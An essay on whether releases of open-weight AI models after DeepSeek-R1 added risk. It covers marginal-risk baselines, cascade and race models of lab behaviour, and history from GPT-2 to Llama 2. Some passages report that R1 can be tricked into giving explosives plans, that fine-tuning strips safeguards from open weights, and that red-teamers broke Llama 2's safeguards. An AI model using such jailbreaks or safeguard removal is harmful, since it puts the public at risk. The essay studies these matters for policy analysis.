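# Follow-on AI releases after DeepSeek-R1 and the argument that the capability was already public

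## What DeepSeek-R1 was and what the "already out there" argument claims

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers a question. Anyone could download R1 and run it on their own machines. On tests of mathematics and programming it scored about as well as o1, the reasoning model that the American company OpenAI was then selling, and DeepSeek charged less than a twentieth of OpenAI's price. Labs in the United States, Europe and China released models in the months that followed. Some developers make the "already out there" argument, which claims that publishing a capable model adds little danger when others have already published something similar. People dispute what role this argument plays in labs' decisions. A lab may make it because a rival's release has changed its view of the danger, or because it was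 going to release anyway and wants a respectable justification.

### R1 and its distance from o1

DeepSeek gave its rivals notice of R1 by releasing an early preview, which the online education company DeepLearning.AI covered in *Reasoning Revealed*. Users got 50 free messages a day, and DeepSeek promised to open the model later but did not give a date.

DeepSeek released R1 together with six smaller models. R1 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model does. DeepSeek put them online under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work. In its release notice, DeepSeek (2025) invited developers to "Distill & commercialize freely!" To distil a model is to train another, usually smaller, model on its outputs. DeepSeek made the six smaller models this way, starting from open models by Alibaba and Meta. They range from 1.5 billion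 to 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek rated the two largest on par with o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model. R1 needs data-centre hardware, but the smallest of the six will run on a laptop.

R1 also displayed its reasoning steps, unlike o1. According to the launch announcement as given in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, programmers could collect those steps through DeepSeek's paid service. The licence allowed programmers to train other models on them.

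The method was public too. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes rewarding the model for correct answers to problems whose answers a computer can check. This training raised the score of an experimental forerunner, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. A later revision of the paper put the cost of the reasoning training at about $294,000, on top of the cost of the base model. Some critics suspected DeepSeek of understating its costs, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found the accusation implausible. Epoch also judged R1 on par with o1 on benchmarks.

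DeepSeek's own comparison is more mixed than "on par" suggests:

| Test | What it measures | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics, % correct | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems, % correct | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software faults, % fixed | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider Polyglot | Code editing, % correct | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science questions, % correct | 71.5 | 75.7 |
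| SimpleQA | Recall of obscure facts, % correct | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 matched o1 on mathematics and on one of the two software tests, but trailed it by 17 points on factual recall. That gap matters for the argument about danger because some worries about misuse concern specialist knowledge more than competition mathematics. DeepSeek had difficulty reaching o1 from mainland China, so it took the o1 figures from OpenAI's reports, and the test conditions may have differed. On Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two anonymous answers, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model on 24 January, after a correction for writing style.

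DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1. VentureBeat compared these prices with o1's $15 and $60, which are about 27 times as high.

DeepSeek-R1's low price frightened investors. On Monday 27 January shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 17%. The Edge Singapore put the loss at $589 billion, the largest one-day loss of value by any company in US stock-market history and more than double the previous record. Nusca (2025) reported in *Fortune* that other chipmakers also had double-digit falls. The headline of another Fortune article, *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025), reflects the mood of the press. The market was reacting to a threat to American companies' business, and any explanation of what those companies did next has to allow for that pressure.

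### Why nobody can take back a weight release

R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters, or weights, and run and modify them. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and users reach it only through a service that the developer can monitor, restrict or withdraw. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes a table of the gradations between the two. For example, some closed developers let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) without handing over the weights. DeepSeek described R1 as "fully open-source", but Bengio and colleagues reserve that term for releases that include the training data and code, and they class R1 as open-weight.

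A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up several kinds of control. It can no longer see who uses the model or for what. Users can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning and share the modified version with others. Sites such as Hugging Face, the main repository for open models, can delete a listing, which deters casual misusers, but copies remain on private machines and people can share them directly. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which studied open weights for the White House in 2024, gave the example of the French company Mistral, which published a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point to shut down. A developer can also publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it.

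Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek acknowledged that attackers could trick R1 into producing dangerous material such as plans for making explosives, that its better reasoning made such plans more workable, and that fine-tuning could undo a public model's protections. They rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with an OpenAI model from May 2024. R1 reached a higher standard only with a separate risk-control system, which anyone running the weights at home can leave out.

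*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes open release as one-directional, because a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can never take them back. A company that runs a closed model can see what goes wrong, then repair or withdraw the model. A company that publishes weights sees less of what goes wrong, and what it learns is mostly useful for the next release, its own or a rival's.

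### Marginal risk and the baseline

When R1 appeared, specialists largely agreed that open releases should be judged by marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds compared with a stated alternative, rather than by total risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published the same month, described a "high-level consensus" on this test. The alternative, or baseline, might be web search, last year's models or a rival's current model.

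Suppose the yearly chance of a crippling attack on a hospital network is 2% when criminals have only web search and ordinary hacking tools. Last year's open-weight models raise it to 3%, and a rival's new open-weight model raises it to 4%. A second lab then publishes a slightly better model, which brings the total risk to 4.4%. The marginal risk of that release is 0.4 percentage points compared with the rival's model, 1.4 compared with last year's models and 2.4 compared with web search and ordinary tools. All three figures are correct, but a lab that wants to publish will prefer the smallest.

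The baseline also moves. The next lab will start from 4.4%, and if it too raises the chance by a tenth, it can call its contribution small. Ten releases of this kind, counting the one that started from 4%, take the chance past 10%, though each lab adds only a tenth to the level it started from. Bengio and colleagues give the same warning in general terms in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where they call judging each open release against the last one "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

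Much of this framework comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024). They asked analysts to name a specific threat, describe the existing risk and defences, show what open models add, consider how easily defenders could adapt, and state the remaining uncertainty. They checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. In two case studies of their own, they found that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, on the evidence of early 2024, but a good deal to the risk from fake sexual images of real people. They said the framework was not a complete basis for release decisions, because it does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

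People who agree that a weight release is final can still draw opposite conclusions about using existing models as the baseline. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) gave extra weight to the comparison with existing models because the company could do little after an open release. *Intolerable Risk* concludes from the same fact that this comparison cannot be enough, since every open release permanently adds to the baseline. The second inference seems stronger for total risk, while OpenAI's makes sense for the narrower question of how much difference one company's decision makes.

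### Three claims inside one argument

"It's already out there" usually bundles three separate claims, and they need separate evidence.

The availability claim is that people who want the capability can already get it elsewhere. Whether this is true depends on what "elsewhere" means. Before 20 January 2025, a developer with an o1-class model could point to o1, but o1 was a closed model whose owner could refuse requests and cut off accounts. After that date, developers could point to R1's weights on a public website, which made the availability claim much easier to defend. The claim still fails if the new model is better than R1 at the relevant capability, or becomes better after fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to measure the most capability a well-resourced outsider could get from the weights, rather than the capability of the model as released.

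People use availability to support the small-addition claim, that one more release does little further harm. Tse and colleagues accept a version of this claim, considering the added risk minimal where an open model merely replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. But a second model of equal ability can still add harm if it costs less to run, fits on smaller machines or is easier to modify. DeepSeek's distilled versions, for example, brought some of R1's ability to people who could never have run R1. Tse and colleagues also concede that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with what is already available, so developers often assert the small-addition claim without having measured it.

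The claim that a release adds little risk can be true even when the total danger is very great. In the hospital example, the second lab adds 0.4 points to a risk that may already be intolerable, and the addition would look no bigger if the rival's model had already caused a catastrophe. NTIA favoured marginal analysis so that government would not treat open models more harshly than equally risky alternatives, but it added that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe one.

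The track-record claim is that such models are less dangerous than people feared, because a rival published a comparable one and no disaster followed. Of the three claims, only this one is about how dangerous the models are. A lab can accept the other two, which concern the market and how much its own choice matters, and still think the technology is as dangerous as before.

The absence of visible harm so far is evidence of safety only to the extent that a dangerous model would have caused visible harm by now. Attackers need time to adapt a model, victims may never find out that a model was involved, and nobody can monitor copies on private machines. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) accept in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models had not yet led to widespread catastrophic misuse, but warn against reading this as evidence of safety. That goes slightly too far, since months without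 visible harm are some evidence, at least about kinds of misuse that are quick and conspicuous. They are weak evidence about slow or hidden misuse, and even weaker evidence about the next, more capable model.

### Learning, competition, or a reason found afterwards

There are three possible explanations for what the labs did after R1. The first is informational learning, in which a rival's release, or what followed it, changed a lab's estimate of the danger. The second is competitive pressure, in which the rival's release gave the lab more to lose by waiting, so it published sooner whatever it believed about the danger. The third is rationalization, in which the lab used the "already out there" argument to justify a decision it would have made anyway. Competitive pressure and rationalization can easily both be true, and each of the three may apply to different people within a single company.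 A bad motive doesn't make the argument false, since a lab that publishes only to keep its customers may still be right that its model adds little to what is already public.

Several kinds of evidence can help decide between these explanations. Theoretical models of learning and of racing make different predictions, for instance about whether a lab ever slows down because of a rival's release. Release dates show who released a model and how quickly, although a short gap may only mean that the model was already finished. Safety policies are useful because labs wrote them before particular decisions, and some include clauses about what rivals do. Experiments comparing a new model with public ones show whether a lab tried to check the availability and small-addition claims before relying on them. Measurements of how far open-weight models trail closed ones help show whether the availability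 claim was true on a given date. Testimony from insiders and executives, together with companies' lobbying records, is the most direct evidence of motive, but most of the people who supply it have a stake in the answer.

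## What theory predicts if labs learn from rivals and if they only compete with them

Economists' models of people who decide in turn, each seeing what the others chose, fit a lab that learns about danger from its rivals. Their models of races in which a competitor can gain ground by taking less care fit a lab that only competes with its rivals. In both kinds of model, one lab's release can set off releases by others, so closely spaced dates are compatible with either. The models differ on other points that outsiders can sometimes observe.

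### Labs that learn from each other's decisions

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of a hundred diners who arrive one at a time and choose between two restaurants, A and B. All of them know there is a 51% chance that A is better, and each also has an equally reliable private tip. Ninety-nine diners have tips that favour B, but the one whose tip favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second diner works out what the first one's tip must have been and sees that it cancels her own, so she relies on the 51% and also goes to A. She would have gone there whatever her tip, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and reasons as she did. All hundred eat at A, although their tips taken together make it almost certain that B is better.

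*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) uses similar reasoning in a model that applies easily to labs. Suppose several labs have built similar AI models, and releasing such a model is either safe or dangerous, with equal probability. Each lab privately tests its model, and the test gives the right answer two times in three, with errors independent across labs. The labs decide in a fixed order, and each sees whether earlier labs released or withheld but not their test results. A lab releases its model if it thinks release is more likely to be safe than dangerous, and tosses a coin if it thinks the two are equally likely.

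Suppose the models are in fact dangerous. Lab 1 has only its own test result, so it withholds after a warning and releases after an all-clear. Lab 2 can infer Lab 1's result from its decision. If its own result agrees, it does the same as Lab 1. If the results conflict, they cancel out and Lab 2 tosses the coin.

| Lab 1's test | Lab 2's test | Probability | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Warning | 4/9 | Both withhold |
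| Warning | All-clear | 2/9 | Both withhold (1/9), or only Lab 2 releases (1/9) |
| All-clear | Warning | 2/9 | Both release (1/9), or only Lab 1 releases (1/9) |
| All-clear | All-clear | 1/9 | Both release |

The chance that both withhold, the right decision here, is 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9. The chance that both release is 2/9, as is the chance that they split.

Suppose Lab 3 sees two releases and gets a warning from its own test. Two releases have a probability of 5/9 if the models are safe and 2/9 if they are dangerous, so they favour safety by 5 to 2. A warning is twice as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, which cuts the odds to 5 to 4. Lab 3 puts the chance of safety at 56% and releases despite the warning. It would also have released after an all-clear, so Lab 4 learns nothing from its decision and faces the same odds. This is an information cascade, in which later labs copy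 earlier ones and stop using their own evidence. Only the first two of the nine releases that the tenth lab sees are informative.

If Labs 1 and 2 make different decisions, the decisions cancel and Lab 3 is in the same position as Lab 1. The chance that no cascade has begun is 4/81, about 5%, after four labs, and it keeps falling. On average, five right cascades form for every two wrong ones, so in the long run the labs settle on the wrong decision with probability 2/7, or 29%. If the test has reliability p, the probability of a right cascade is p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)], which is 5/7 when p = 2/3.

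A lab that ignored its rivals and trusted its own test would be wrong 33% of the time, so watching rivals helps very little. But nine labs that shared their test results and followed the majority would be wrong only about 14% of the time.

Real labs differ from these in several ways. No lab should release a possibly catastrophic model just because it is slightly more likely to be safe than dangerous. But a stricter standard does not remove the problem. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that cascades eventually start under a wide range of costs and benefits.

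Labs also see rivals' releases more easily than the models rivals have shelved. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews work by Guarino, Harmgart and Huck on this kind of case, in which people see how many others adopted something but not how many declined, and do not know their own place in the queue. The only possible cascade is towards adoption, and in a large population it happens whether or not adoption is the right choice. The result is less stark for labs, which know roughly who their competitors are and how long they have had a model. But a lab that overlooks shelved models will still overestimate how many rivals thought their own models safe.

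Testing also costs money, and even a small cost changes the outcome. After Lab 1 releases, Lab 2 estimates a two-in-three chance that releasing is safe. A warning from its own test would only lower that chance to one in two, which gives it no reason to change its decision, and an all-clear would support the release it already planned. If the test costs anything, Lab 2 therefore skips it and copies Lab 1, as does every later lab. The whole industry then depends on a single test that is wrong a third of the time.

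Cascades are also easy to break, because one public finding can make the next lab's own test decisive again. If fifty labs have released and an independent group then publishes a warning exactly as reliable as one lab's private test, the odds of safety drop from 5:2 to 5:4. If the next lab's own test also gives a warning, the odds fall to 5:8 and the lab withholds its model.

Rivals can learn more from an open-weight release than from the decision to release alone, because they can download the model, test it and watch what happens afterwards. This extra evidence should lead to better decisions than in the cascade, although Bikhchandani and colleagues warn in their 2021 review that a group can settle on the worse option even when everyone sees the results of past choices. People learn about the options that someone has tried, so if every lab releases, nobody finds out what waiting would have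 achieved.

### Labs that only compete

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works, and if it doesn't work, it causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e*, the "enmity", measures how much the team minds losing.

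When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader sets its safety level to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.6 and enmity of 0.8, that level is 0.75. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.75 − 0.6 = 0.15, so its AI would work less than 15% of the time and its expected payoff would be below 0.15. If it lets the leader win, it gets 0.2 in the 75% of cases where the leader's AI works, an expected payoff of 0.15. The second team therefore gains nothing by cutting its safety, and the leader can stay at 0.75.

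If the rival then closes the gap to 0.2, the leader's safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises from 25% to 75%. The smaller gap alone causes this change, since the teams knew all along how dangerous carelessness was.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended this model to states and added luck, so that the more capable side does not always win. They found that two states compete less and take more care when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety to win when they learn that they are close. In their model, open knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous than secrecy does only when a small lead almost guarantees victory.

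One of their examples is Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority in the American satellite programme. He changed his mind after the launch, and the first American satellite flew in January 1958. The Americans learned from Sputnik how far the Soviets had got, not how to build a satellite. Even a mistaken estimate of a rival's progress can speed up a country's work. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

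American labs could have learned from R1 in the same way. R1 showed that a Chinese competitor was close behind, which is a reason to hurry. A lab that says R1 changed its thinking may mean only that it learned how close the competitor was, and its estimate of the danger may not have changed.

Both race models describe how much care a competitor takes, and neither includes release dates. An example with invented figures shows how competitive pressure can also change a release date. A lab can release a model now or test it for six more months. It believes that releasing now carries a 3% chance of an incident that would cost it $1 billion, and that more testing would cut the chance to 1%. Releasing now therefore adds an expected cost of 2% of $1 billion, or $20 million. While no rival offers a comparable model, waiting costs the lab $10 million in sales, so it waits. Then a rival publishes one,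 customers start to leave, and waiting now costs $50 million, so the lab releases its model even though its risk estimates haven't changed.

| What the rival's release changes | Cost of haste | Cost of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival release yet | $20m | $10m | Wait |
| Only the lab's sales | $20m | $50m | Release |
| Only the lab's estimate of danger | $5m | $10m | Release |
| Both, by a little | $15m | $18m | Release |

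In the third case, the lab watches the rival's model and concludes that rushing adds only half a percentage point of risk. In the last case, its estimate of the added risk falls to 1.5 points and the cost of waiting rises to $18 million. Neither change alone would have led it to release. If this lab says it released because it learned something about the danger, that is true but leaves out the higher cost of waiting.

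The $1 billion is only the incident's cost to the lab. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) describes a private lab as maximizing its profit minus its share of the harm, and calculates society's welfare separately. If the lab bears a tenth of the harm, haste in the second case costs society $200 million and saves the lab $50 million.

Competition can also explain why a lab publishes weights instead of selling access. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) cites work that treats opening a model as a competitive choice, made to cut costs or to reach customers who care about price. A lab could open a model for either reason without having any view about how dangerous it is.

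### Why both theories produce clustered dates

In the basic cascade model, the labs act in a fixed order. If they can choose when to act, each has a reason to wait and learn from the others. The lab with the most reliable evidence has the least to gain from waiting, so it moves first. The rest then follow at once, because its decision is stronger evidence than their own information. Bikhchandani and colleagues call such cascades "explosive" in the 2021 review, since a quiet period ends in a burst of activity. Competition also produces a burst, but it does so because one release makes waiting worse for every rival at the same time.

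Researchers who study financial markets have the same difficulty explaining why investors move together. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2001), in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, list reputation, payoffs and learning among the possible causes. A manager may copy others because a shared mistake does less damage to a career. Lab executives could have this motive too, and "it was already out there" would be a useful defence for them.

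A lab can learn from rivals and compete with them at the same time, and the combination makes the learning worse. The 2021 review adds to the cascade model a small reward for choosing what earlier actors chose. When Lab 2's warning cancels out Lab 1's release, the reward leads Lab 2 to release instead of flipping a coin. Every later lab also releases. The industry then follows Lab 1's single test and is wrong a third of the time, compared with two times in seven without the reward. Even an arbitrarily small reward has this effect.

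Competition also makes a release weaker evidence of safety. Suppose everyone knows there is a 50% chance that commercial pressure will make Lab 1 release regardless of its test result. Lab 1 then releases with probability 5/6 if the models are safe and 2/3 if they are dangerous, so its release favours safety by only 5 to 4. If Lab 2's own test gives a warning, Lab 2 puts the chance of safety at 38% and withholds. A lab that takes comfort from a rival's release therefore needs to consider whether the rival was itself responding to competition, in which case the release may offer little reassurance.

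### Five tests of what a lab was doing

Neither theory covers the reasons labs give in public. A lab that has already decided to release for commercial reasons can easily give the same reasons as one that has learned from its rivals, so its conduct is better evidence. Five questions about that conduct are useful.

If a lab kept to a release date it had set before the rival's release, neither learning nor competition explains the timing. OpenAI's o3-mini, for instance, came out eleven days after R1, but OpenAI had announced it the month before. If the lab did move its date, the rival's release mattered, but the move alone doesn't show why. In the invented example, a lab may stop waiting because its sales or its estimate of danger has changed. The speed of the response is a clue, because a lab that brings a release forward within days cannot have learned much from the rival's track record,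 though it may have drawn a conclusion from the rival's decision to publish. Looking only at dates can also miss a competitive response. In the race models, competitors respond by taking less care, and a lab could do that by keeping its date and shortening its tests.

The second question is whether the lab examined the rival's model before relying on it. When the weights are public, a lab can run its own danger tests on them, as OpenAI did with rival models before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Tests run before the lab decides are strong evidence that it wanted to know the results, and stronger still if it said beforehand which result would stop it. Tests begun after the decision may be meant to justify it. A lack of tests is harder to interpret, because it could reflect indifference, but the cascade model also predicts that later labs will skip tests that cost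 money when they can learn from earlier labs' decisions.

A lab that treats a rival's uneventful release as good news should also respond to bad news, such as evidence that criminals are using the rival's model, and to a rival's decision to hold back. If it responds only to reassuring evidence, it is probably rationalizing. Learning is easiest to distinguish from competition when the news about danger changes but the market does not. If labs have been copying one another, a little public evidence should be enough to make them change course even after many releases, as in the example of the fifty releases. The 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues contrasts this with conformity based on payoffs, which grows stronger as more people join. Labs that keep releasing after a clear public warning therefore look more like competitors than learners, unless they had good reason to think the warning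 was mistaken.

Caution in response to bad news is weaker evidence of learning from rivals. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that care only about profit and choose how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and if the leading firm gets too far ahead of it, a disaster may end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, only racing is stable, in the sense that neither firm gains by departing from it. When the risk is high, only restraint is stable. In between, both are possible, and each firm may hold back because the other does. Two selfish firms can thus respond to higher risk and to each other's restraint without learning anything about danger from each other's releases. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal progress for a time, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival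 reacts.

The fourth test is whether the lab uses the argument only where capabilities match. Commey points out that withholding a model delays only people who have no other route to a comparable capability, and that a substitute has to be adequate for a particular task. A public model that finds software flaws as well as the new one does may still be much worse at carrying out an attack. Access to substitutes also varies by user. In Commey's baseline, which uses assumed figures, well-resourced attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a withheld model, and ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. After one year, a well-resourced attacker has a 61% chance of having a substitute and an ordinary defender has a 50% chance. A casual attacker with no other route has almost no chance, so a release gives that person nearly the full benefit of the model. A lab that sincerely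 relied on the argument would specify the capability and users it had in mind, and would drop the argument for anything its new model did better.

A lab's claim that a capability was already public is good evidence of rationalization, or at least of carelessness, if its model's capabilities do not match those of the models already released. Making the claim only when they match is weaker evidence that the lab believes it, because competition alone can make a lab wait until it has caught up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states deploying risky technologies and finds that a state that is behind and only moderately hostile to the leader will not use the technology until it catches up. A lab in that position would release once it caught up, whether or not it believed the public models were substitutes for its own.

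The fifth question is whether the lab has ever delayed or withheld a model. A lab that is really learning should sometimes reach an unwelcome conclusion, so one that has released every model on schedule, through good news and bad, gives little sign that the evidence could have stopped it. It may never have built a dangerous model, though, so the test is more informative for labs that have made many risky decisions. A delay doesn't prove learning either. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team whose lead is at least as large as its enmity chooses full safety because it loses nothing by being careful, and a lab far ahead of its competitors can likewise wait with little risk of losing its lead. The strongest evidence would be a lab holding back a model while a close rival was selling a comparable one. Outsiders may never hear of such cases, since a lab has no obligation to announce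 a model it withholds.

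## Open-weight releases before DeepSeek-R1, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1

Nearly six years before R1, labs were considering what others could publish. The best-documented early case is GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and released in four stages over nine months.

### GPT-2 and its copies

GPT-2 continues whatever text a user gives it, and its largest version has 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish only a much smaller version, because people could use the full one to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding the weights would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish.

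| Month in 2019 | Version released (parameters) | What OpenAI said about other people's models |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Some researchers could reproduce the full model |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a model about this good |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had published the full size |
| November | 1.5 billion | Larger models had come out since August, but OpenAI had kept to its plan |

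OpenAI cited replication most openly in May, when it wrote that an "evolving replication landscape" had informed its choice. It also considered signs of misuse and the demand for good uses. This was a weak form of the argument that the capability was already available, because it concerned who could build such a model, not who had published one. A spammer without the money or skill to train a model still gained a good deal from a free download.

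Several other groups also held back. Hugging Face kept its large GPT-2-style model private, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington published only the smaller versions of theirs. The start-up AI21 Labs limited its release to a version "equivalent in size" to those already public, whereas later labs more often cited public models as a reason to go further.

Connor Leahy of the Technical University of Munich planned to publish his attempt to copy the full GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to other researchers, according to OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). In *Addendum*, a note on the copy's quality, he accepted that releasing it would have less effect than releasing the original, but he still expected some effect and thought publication would undermine his message. Aaron Gokaslan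 and Vanya Cohen of Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

OpenAI still waited until November to release the full model. Its main new evidence was a Cornell University survey in which people rated the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small increase from the 774-million version to the full model made it more inclined to release. That comparison was with a version OpenAI had itself released in August, and the full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million version released in May. Solaiman and colleagues similarly argued that "security through obscurity" no longer worked, because OpenAI had already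 described the method and released a smaller model, so motivated people could reproduce the rest.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI also monitored online forums and found some talk of misuse but no sign that anyone was acting on it, though it admitted it could not see what governments and skilled criminals were doing.

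Replication persuaded OpenAI that withholding achieved less and less, but it does not explain the timing of the full release. By August OpenAI already planned to publish the full model within a few months, and it said that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million version could change that plan. Naming those conditions in advance is a sign of learning, though OpenAI risked little by waiting because it did not yet sell a language model and had no customers to lose. It also had trouble learning from its peers. Solaiman and colleagues say the company was "largely unable" to find out how far other replication efforts had got, because labs kept unpublished work private.

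### The LLaMA leak and Alpaca

Meta also began with restrictions. In *Introducing LLaMA* (24 February 2023), it announced four language models of 7 to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights to researchers approved case by case, under a licence that barred commercial use, and said it did this "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". The dangers it discussed were bias, toxic comments and invented facts.

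A week later someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. In 2022 the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, had also leaked, 12 days after its developer opened a hosted version, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* described LLaMA as the most capable language model then available to the public. A Meta spokesperson defended the approval process as a balance between responsibility and openness. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the episode as "a kind of 'race to the bottom'" and thought Meta was using openness to stand out from its competitors. Anthropic develops closed models, so Clark had a commercial interest in that view, though Meta's own arguments in 2024 partly support it.

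Ten days after the leak, a Stanford group showed how cheaply others could build on LLaMA. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started with 175 instructions and answers written by people and used a closed OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to generate 52,000 more for under $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on them, which took three hours on eight data-centre chips and cost less than $100. Five of the students who built Alpaca compared its answers blind with the OpenAI model's, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89. The test was small and used everyday requests, and the group acknowledged that Alpaca invented facts more often than the OpenAI model. Still, for under $600 they had reproduced much of a closed model's conversational ability in a model that ran on modest hardware.

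*Alpaca* gives an early and unusually clear version of the "already out there" argument. Taori and colleagues accepted that publishing their recipe would help bad actors as well as researchers, but judged the benefits greater. They then concluded that releasing the data, code and weights added "minimal further risk", because the recipe was so simple. They were comparing this risk with the risk of a recipe they had chosen to publish themselves. The argument holds for people who can follow the recipe, but a finished model also helps people who can't. The recipe also needed LLaMA's weights, which Meta had meant to restrict.

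The group soon took down its public demo, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters, but the recipe and data stayed public. The demo was the only part of the project the group could monitor and switch off.

In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They said Meta appeared to have done no "meaningful risk assessment" before releasing LLaMA and should have expected the model to spread. They also said that when asked for a note in which the writer poses as someone's son and begs for money, ChatGPT, a closed model, refused and LLaMA wrote it. They asked whether Meta had any rule for deciding when a model was too capable to publish.

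### Llama 2 and the crowded year of 2023

On 18 July 2023, six weeks after the letter, Meta (2023) dropped the approval process and released Llama 2, with up to 70 billion parameters, free for research and commercial use. Its announcement did not mention the leak. Meta reported more than 100,000 requests for access to the first model and noted that developers had already released "dozens" of language models, but it cited those models as proof of progress, not as a reason to think its own was harmless. It argued that open release was safer because many outsiders would find faults and help fix them, which is a stronger argument for the safety of the next model than for that of the one already released.

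Meta had more than 350 people try to provoke harmful answers from Llama 2, according to *Llama 2* (2023). Over several rounds of testing and retraining, the number of prompts an expert could find per hour that broke the smallest model's safeguards fell from 1.8 to 0.45. Meta also gave about 2,000 hostile prompts to Llama 2 and to rival models, including ChatGPT and the open-weight Falcon. Llama 2's answers broke the rules about as rarely as those of the best rivals, or more rarely. In one comparison, the rate was 3.88% for Falcon and 4.45% for a mid-sized Llama 2, but Falcon's rate was low partly because its answers were short and unhelpful.

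These tests measured how often a model misbehaves as shipped, not how much help a determined user could get after removing the safeguards. Meta also tested whether the model could help people make weapons, but reported only that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated", without giving a baseline. Llama 2 is therefore weak evidence that Meta had tested the availability or small-addition claims.

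The evidence for a competitive motive is better. Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023) pointed out that an open model could win developers over from OpenAI. The licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which kept the model from Meta's largest competitors. Meta was also no longer the only supplier of strong open-weight models.

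| Month in 2023 | Model | Developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Falcon 40B | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | 40 billion |
| July | Llama 2 | Meta, United States | up to 70 billion |
| August | Qwen-7B | Alibaba, China | 7 billion |
| September | Mistral 7B | Mistral, France | 7 billion |
| November | Yi-34B | 01.AI, China | 34 billion |
| December | Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral, France | 47 billion |

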